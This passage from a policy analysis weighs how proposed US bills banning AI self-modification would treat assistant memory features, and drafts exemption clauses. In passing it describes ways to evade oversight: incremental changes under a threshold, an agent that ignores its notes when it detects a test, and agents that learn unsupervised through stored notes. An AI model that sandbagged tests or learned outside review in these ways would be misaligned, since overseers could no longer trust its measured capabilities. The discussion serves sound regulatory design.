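| Oregon, SB 1546 | In force from January 2027 | Yes, with two other conditions | No | Probably not |
| California, SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Only indirectly | No | Arguable |
| Washington, HB 2225 | In force from January 2027 | Only indirectly | No | Arguable |
| Colorado, HB 26-1263 | In force from January 2027 | No | No | Probably |
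| GUARD Act | Approved by a Senate committee in 2026 | No | No | Arguable |

### What happens when a definition reaches too far

If a court decided that ChatGPT was an AI companion under New York law, the consequences for memory would be small. ChatGPT would still remember, for example, that a user is vegetarian. The notice rule, quoted in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702* (2026), requires a company to tell the user at the start of an interaction that she is not communicating with a human, though it need not do so more than once a day. During a continuing interaction, the company must repeat the notice at least every three hours.

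The same mistake would have much more serious consequences under the GUARD Act. When the law took effect, companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts and restore each one only after verifying that its owner was an adult. Minors would lose access. The original bill required age checks for all AI chatbots, so nearly every ChatGPT user would have had to prove their age. The committee limited this requirement, the bill's most burdensome, to companions, which gave companies and regulators more reason to fight over which products are companions.

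The earlier calculation about withdrawing a feature helps explain the difference. In that example, a company dropped a feature worth $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. Suppose the law instead lets the company keep the feature if it displays notices and meets some other duties, at a cost of $2 million. The company would then do better to comply, even though its lawyers think the law probably doesn't apply. Under a ban, it can comply only by removing the feature.

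Complying with these duties can still be expensive. Oregon's law requires a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts, and injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Colorado's law requires companies to estimate users' ages. Small companies might withdraw a product to avoid these costs, as they might under a ban.

Notices may help a lonely teenager remember that she is talking to software, but they would not slow down a system that was designing its own successor. Lawmakers who want to stop such a system need a prohibition, and an error in its definition would do more harm than an error in New York's definition.

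Lawmakers could reduce that harm by using two definitions, a broad one for light duties and a narrow one for the prohibition. The House version of the GUARD Act does this, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), one of its sponsors. It would require all AI chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, but would ban only companion chatbots for minors. In a law on self-modification, the broad definition could include assistants that rewrite their own memories, and their makers would only have to report how the process works. To exclude memory features, the prohibition would need to cover only changes that meet several conditions at once, such as raising a system's general ability and going ahead without human review.

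## Exemptions that would keep memory features legal and what each lets through

A legislature could exempt memory features from a ban instead of leaving the question to the courts. One bill before Congress may need such an exemption. The Standard reports that the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would temporarily bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning any system that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further.) If the bill leaves "modify" undefined, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI modifies ChatGPT every time it updates ChatGPT's memory of a user.

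On December 4, Khanna repeated his call for a global pause on RSI, which he explained as recursive self-improvement or self-improving AI, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. His language is loose too, because "self-improving AI" could cover much more than models that design their successors.

If a court decided that an AI system includes its memory store, clause A, "No AI system may modify itself", would probably make background synthesis and topic files illegal. Each of the five exemptions below would make at least some memory features legal. Their wordings are invented examples, not quotations from any bill.

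A good exemption keeps ordinary memory legal but doesn't let through the unsupervised learning that worries the ban's supporters. Five hard cases help to test this:

- weights for one user: an assistant trains a small set of extra weights on a user's letters, so that its drafts sound like her
- a saved script: an agent saves a note with a short program that corrects the dates in her sales file, and runs it every month
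- rewritten instructions: after each failed task, an agent rewrites the standing instructions it follows on all later tasks
- a pooled store: an assistant collects lessons from many users' work and supplies them to everyone
- shared memory: what a user says in chat also guides an agent.

Claude's chat and Cowork already share memory. In Anthropic's example, a user explains once in chat how her team defines its metrics, and Cowork uses those definitions in every quarterly review it prepares. Claude Tag, which puts Claude in a company's Slack channels, also has a pooled store on a small scale. Anthropic says Claude can save notes from any public channel and reads them in every channel of the same workspace. The help pages for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't describe weights trained for a single user.

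### Counting only changes to weights or code

This exemption is a constructed example: "An AI system modifies itself only if it changes its model weights, including any weights added for one user, or the program code that runs it."

All the memory features of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini pass, for the same reason that clause C doesn't catch them.

A regulator could also check compliance easily with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. If even one weight changes, the string almost certainly changes too. An inspector who gets the same string in March and June can be confident that the weights are the same, as long as she examined the file the company's servers were using. To check for changes to the code, she could read the log in which programmers record them.

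The wording mentions added weights because a company can personalize a model without touching the original numbers. Suppose one of the model's tables of weights, W, has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million numbers. The company trains two thin tables for one user, B with 4,000 rows and 8 columns and A with 8 rows and 4,000 columns. When she asks a question, the software uses

W_user = W + BA

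B and A together have only 64,000 numbers, 0.4% of the original 16 million, so the company could store a separate pair for each user. If the exemption didn't mention added weights, the company could say that W had never changed. Mentioning them makes it illegal for an assistant to train B and A itself.

A saved script is a less clear case because an agent runs it like any other program, but it's part of a note and doesn't run the assistant itself.

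The main weakness of this exemption is that an agent can learn without changing its weights or code. The AppWorld agent's score rose by 17 points from notes alone. A developer who wanted an agent to improve unsupervised could put all its lessons in the memory store or the instructions, and the hash would never change. Claude Tag users already do a supervised version of this. After correcting a mistake, they can tell Claude to update its memory "so this doesn't happen again", which Anthropic says makes the fix last. A developer could have an agent update its memory after every failure without being asked.

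### Exempting facts and preferences

Constructed wording: "Storing a fact about a user, or a preference that the user has expressed, is not a modification."

An exemption for facts about a user and preferences the user has expressed would allow a note that the user is vegetarian, and most of what people would expect an assistant to remember. An agent that writes its own instructions would still be banned, because an instruction like "check whether the list continues on another page" is neither a fact about the user nor a stated preference.

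But memory stores also hold facts about other people, such as how a user's manager likes updates written. Google requires a user to turn on face grouping in Google Photos and select her own face before Gemini can personalize answers from her photos. The other faces in those photos belong to people who may never have used Gemini. A drafter could extend the exemption to "a user and the people, places and work in her life", but that would cover almost any note an assistant might write.

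Guesses are a problem too. The Austrian news site Heute, in *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, warns that ChatGPT may treat someone who spent a week looking up repair instructions as a handyman, or assume that a person who searched for places near a holiday destination lives there. A wrong guess isn't a fact, so on a literal reading ChatGPT would be acting illegally only when it guessed wrong, and OpenAI couldn't know in advance which notes were wrong.

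To enforce the exemption, a regulator would need a sample of notes and the messages behind them. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a product for developers with an audit log that records which agent and session each memory came from. Consumer assistants would need similar records. If 1% of notes broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would probably include at least one of them, since the chance of missing them all would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. But the inspector would have to read people's private notes, including some about their health.

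A developer could exploit the exemption by turning lessons into preferences. After a failed task, the agent asks, "Would you like me to check every page in future?" and the user clicks yes, which makes the lesson a preference she has expressed. Weights trained on her letters might also qualify, because the developer could say that B and A store her taste in writing, much as a music recommender stores a listener's taste in songs.

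### Exempting what the user can see, edit and delete

Constructed wording: "A change is exempt if the user can read it in full, edit it and delete it."

Claude's topic files qualify for this exemption because Anthropic says users can read, edit and delete everything Claude remembers. ChatGPT's older list of saved memories and Gemini's saved instructions should qualify too.

ChatGPT's background synthesis fails because users see only a summary, which may leave details out. The Glasp blog post about the change says "the audit trail shrank" when OpenAI replaced the list. Gemini's memory of past chats also fails because, according to Engadget, its summary lists only the major details. Google officially limits the summary to paying subscribers, so an American on a free plan might not see even those.

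OpenAI and Google could fix this by showing users everything the assistant has stored. A regulator could then open a test account, mention 50 invented facts over several weeks, and compare the memory page with the company's logs of the text sent to the model. She could also delete ten of the facts and check a month later whether they still affected answers. A record of edits, like the one Gemini keeps, would help. OpenAI says some versions of ChatGPT's saved-memory page also have a version history.

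The wording requires only that users be able to look, and they may look too late or not at all. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that because Claude saves during a chat, users lose the pause at the end when they might have decided the conversation wasn't worth keeping. A developer could also hide an important change among thousands of dull ones. 3,000 notes of twenty words each come to 60,000 words, about the length of a short novel.

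Even a user who reads every line may have no reason to object, and she'll probably be pleased if an agent has taught itself to write better software. The exemption also covers agents inside AI companies, where the user is an engineer. A research agent could legally rewrite its own instructions every night as long as the engineer could open the file, even if she never did. User control protects privacy well, but it does little to protect the public from a dangerous system.

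### Exempting changes that add no general capability

Constructed wording: "A change is exempt unless it materially raises the system's score on general capability tests published by the regulator."

Unlike the other four, this exemption depends on what a change does, regardless of its form. It would probably allow weights trained to imitate one person's letters, and forbid an agent's notes if they made the agent better at everyone's tasks. Personal memories in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would presumably pass, but no company appears to have confirmed this by publishing a comparison of its chatbot with stored memories and with an empty memory store.

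Whether memory features qualified would depend heavily on the choice of tests. According to Glasp, OpenAI's factual recall score was 41.5% with the 2024 list, about half of what the 2026 system scored. If the regulator counted recall of a user's personal facts as a general capability, ordinary memory would fail by a wide margin. The tests would have to use tasks unrelated to the user.

Small gains are also expensive to measure. Suppose an agent completes about half of a set of n tasks with an empty store, and the regulator wants to know whether its notes add 2 percentage points. If the two runs use separate sets of n tasks, the typical chance error in the difference between the scores is

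√(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = √(0.5/n)

A common rule of thumb is that a gain is reliable only if it is at least twice this error. For a gain of 0.02, √(0.5/n) must be no more than 0.01, so n must be at least 5,000. A gain of 0.17 would need about 70 tasks. Using the same tasks in both runs would usually reduce the number of tasks needed, but an agent that takes an hour per task would still need a lot of computer time.

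The regulator couldn't repeat this for every user, because every store is different and ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users in June 2026, according to Heute. A realistic test would check the process that writes memories, using a few hundred stores either donated by volunteers or filled with the memories of invented users.

The United States has no official set of tests for this purpose, but the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act could help produce one. Harrigan, the bill's co-sponsor, says in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Whitesides that it would give NIST "the visibility it needs to track these capabilities as they develop".

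If the law compared each version of an agent with the one before it and ignored gains under 2 points, a developer could evade it by making twenty changes that each added 1 point, for a total gain of 20. The law therefore has to compare every version with an agent whose memory store is empty. It's harder to stop a developer from building an agent that ignores its best notes whenever it detects a test.

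### Exempting stores confined to one account

Constructed wording: "A change is exempt if it affects only the account in which it was made."

The personal memory features of all three assistants pass, because one user's notes don't affect another user's answers. Claude Tag's workspace notes fail, and so do some of the stores that developers can build with Claude Managed Agents, which several agents can share. The limit could also be narrower than one account, as with ChatGPT's project-only memory, which keeps information inside a single project.

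Training complicates this, because one user's memories may help train a later model that everyone uses. The company, not the assistant, would have made that change, but a regulator could reasonably ask for a record of which memories were used in training.

Leaks between accounts are easy to look for. A regulator could plant an invented fact in one account, such as the name of a nonexistent boat, and ask about it from a hundred others. If the chatbot gave the name in any of them, information would have leaked. General lessons are harder to trace, so the regulator would also need access logs.

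Users can also move memories themselves with import tools, such as those that Google brought to the United Kingdom in April 2026, according to PPC Land. Using these tools to switch assistants isn't dangerous. But a developer could publish an agent's best lessons as a file and invite every customer to import it. The customers would then have a pooled store, even though each had changed only her own account.

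The larger problem is that a dangerous system may need only one account. An AI company could run a research agent in a single internal account and let it learn from thousands of experiments. If everything the agent learned stayed in that account, this exemption would fully protect the company.

### How the hard cases come out

The table shows how each exemption would affect the five hard cases. "Banned" means the exemption doesn't apply, so clause A still forbids the change.

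| Hard case | Weights and code | Facts and preferences | User control | No general gain | One account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for one user | Banned | Arguable | Banned | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Saved script | Arguable | Banned | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt |
| Rewritten instructions | Exempt | Banned | Exempt, if the user can see them | Probably banned | Exempt |
| Pooled store | Exempt | Banned | Arguable | Probably banned | Banned |
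| Shared memory | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt |

Weights for one user stay banned under the user-control exemption because nobody can usefully read or edit 64,000 numbers. Whether the pooled store qualifies is arguable, because "the user" could mean several people. In Claude Tag, anyone in a channel can correct that channel's notes, and an owner can edit or delete any of the workspace's memory files. Shared editing would work badly among strangers, since one user could change everyone else's assistant.

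If the aim is to stop unsupervised learning, the two cases that matter most are rewritten instructions and the pooled store. The facts exemption and the capability exemption leave both banned, but the facts exemption also leaves the harmless script banned. The capability exemption gives sensible results in all five cases but is by far the hardest to enforce. The weights exemption is easy to enforce, but it clearly leaves only one case banned, the weights that imitate one woman's letters.

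### What supporters and critics fear

Supporters of a ban have good reason to worry about exempting stored text, since the weights exemption would let an agent like the one tested on AppWorld learn without anyone supervising it. No sponsor of a ban appears to have said publicly whether stored text should be exempt. The closest published warning is the one about memory in the essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* raises a related concern, though about security and not a ban. It says persistent context "adds another variable" when agents can act through connected systems.

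The sponsors' statements leave room for an exemption. Khanna wants to stop AI that can improve itself and modify its objectives without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. If a ban covered only systems that do both, an assistant could still save a note about someone's diet, because the note doesn't change the assistant's objectives. An agent that rewrites its standing instructions comes much closer to what Khanna wants to stop. The sponsors' press release for the Sanders and Casar bill, reproduced by the Orlando Advocate, says a new federal department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle". That would include the months after release, when an agent's notes build up.

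People who work on these systems are also mainly concerned about automated AI development, a narrower issue than memory. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement cited by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A law could support those tools without restricting what an assistant remembers about a user.

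Critics fear that a badly drafted ban would make ordinary products illegal. Reason made that argument about the Sanders and Casar bill, and starship006 made it about the rule in *A Narrow Path* against AIs improving AIs. Neither discussed an exemption for memory, and there seems to be no published criticism of one, but the same concern applies. The user-control exemption would make ChatGPT's background synthesis illegal because its summary is incomplete, which has nothing to do with whether the synthesis is dangerous. ChatGPT has a billion monthly users, so wrongly removing memory for even 1% of them would affect 10 million people.

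Both concerns are sound, but they are about different kinds of saved notes. Consumers would mostly miss the personal facts. Supporters of a ban worry about lessons on how to do tasks, and most people wouldn't notice if an assistant stopped saving those automatically. So an exemption can cover personal facts broadly as long as it is strict about everything else.

### One clause that combines the exemptions

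A combined clause could use the cheap checks first and require capability tests only where they fail to settle the matter. This wording is also constructed:

1. No AI system may modify itself unless a person qualified to judge the risks has approved the particular change in advance.
2. A change to stored text needs no approval if it meets all of these conditions:
   - the weights and program code stay the same, and the text contains no program that the system can run
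   - the system uses the text only in the account in which it was made
   - either the text records facts about the account holder or preferences she has expressed, and she can read it in full, edit it and delete it; or the text does not materially raise the system's score on general capability tests published by the regulator.
3. Paragraph 2 does not apply to an account that a company uses for AI research and development if the company has trained a system with at least 10²⁵ operations.

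The choice in the last condition of paragraph 2 matters most in practice. A company that shows users a complete list of personal facts doesn't have to run any tests. A company can instead keep a background process that users can't fully inspect, but then it has to show that the process adds no general capability.

Paragraph 3 closes the loophole for research agents inside AI companies. It uses the same threshold as the House bill, so a student who uses Claude to debug a small training program can leave memory on. A large developer could still give its research agent a memory, but a qualified person would have to approve each change.

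The table applies the clause to the three assistants as they worked in late 2026.

| Product and feature | Text only? | One account? | Readable facts, or no general gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, older saved memories | Yes | Yes | Readable list | Exempt |
| ChatGPT, background synthesis | Yes | Yes | Incomplete summary, so it needs a test | Exempt if it passes |
| Claude, personal facts in topic files | Yes | Yes | Readable files | Exempt |
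| Claude, notes on how to do tasks | Yes, unless a note contains a script | Yes | Needs a test | Exempt if it passes |
| Claude Tag, workspace notes | Yes | No | Not relevant | Needs approval |
| Gemini, saved instructions | Yes | Yes | Readable list | Exempt |
| Gemini, memory of past chats | Yes | Yes | Incomplete summary, so it needs a test | Exempt if it passes |
| Gemini, conclusions from connected apps | Yes | Yes | No complete list, so it needs a test | Exempt if it passes |

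Chat search and one-time searches of a mailbox don't appear in the table because they write nothing, so they don't need an exemption.

Claude's consumer memory would qualify most easily, because Anthropic already shows users the files. OpenAI would have to test ChatGPT's background synthesis or show users everything it stores. OpenAI could also go back to the older list, but it would still have to test that system's optional chat history, because details from past chats change over time without appearing in the list. Google would face the same choice for Gemini's memory of past chats. All three companies would probably pass the tests for personal memories.

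### What the combined clause still gets wrong

The clause would ban some harmless things. If a colleague tells Claude Tag to send reports as tables, Claude saves a note that it will also use for other people's requests, so the company would need approval from someone who can judge AI risks, which is absurd for a note about tables. The same rule would apply to the weekly review that Anthropic suggests teams schedule, in which Claude drops outdated entries from a channel's notes. A drafter could fix this by treating a whole workspace as one account, but then a company with 50,000 employees could pool everything its agents learned.

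The script that corrects dates in a sales file and the weights that imitate one user's letters would also need approval. A drafter could exempt short scripts, but a few lines of code can do a lot, especially if they download more code. Small companies might also give up useful features because they can't afford capability tests with thousands of tasks.

The tests could also let through a system that gets better at something they don't cover, or that improves by slightly less than the threshold. The agent that asks "Would you like me to check every page in future?" could still turn its lessons into preferences, which need no test. An inspector might notice if the same preference appeared in a million accounts, but probably not if every agent worded it differently.

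An agent could also keep its lessons outside its memory store. Anthropic advises teams to put longer playbooks in a repository that Claude can read, because long entries crowd out other notes. If Claude could also edit those files, it could change its standing instructions without changing its memory store. Whether the clause applied would depend on whether the repository counted as part of the system, the same question that made the original ban unclear.

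A contractor could get around paragraph 3 by doing research for a large AI company from an ordinary account. The drafter could extend the paragraph to anyone working for such a company, but an inspector would still have trouble identifying those accounts.

Like clause A, the combined clause does not cover a model that designs its successor. That would require a separate rule, such as the waiting period that Amodei has suggested, according to Common Dreams. Such a rule would need no exemption for memory.
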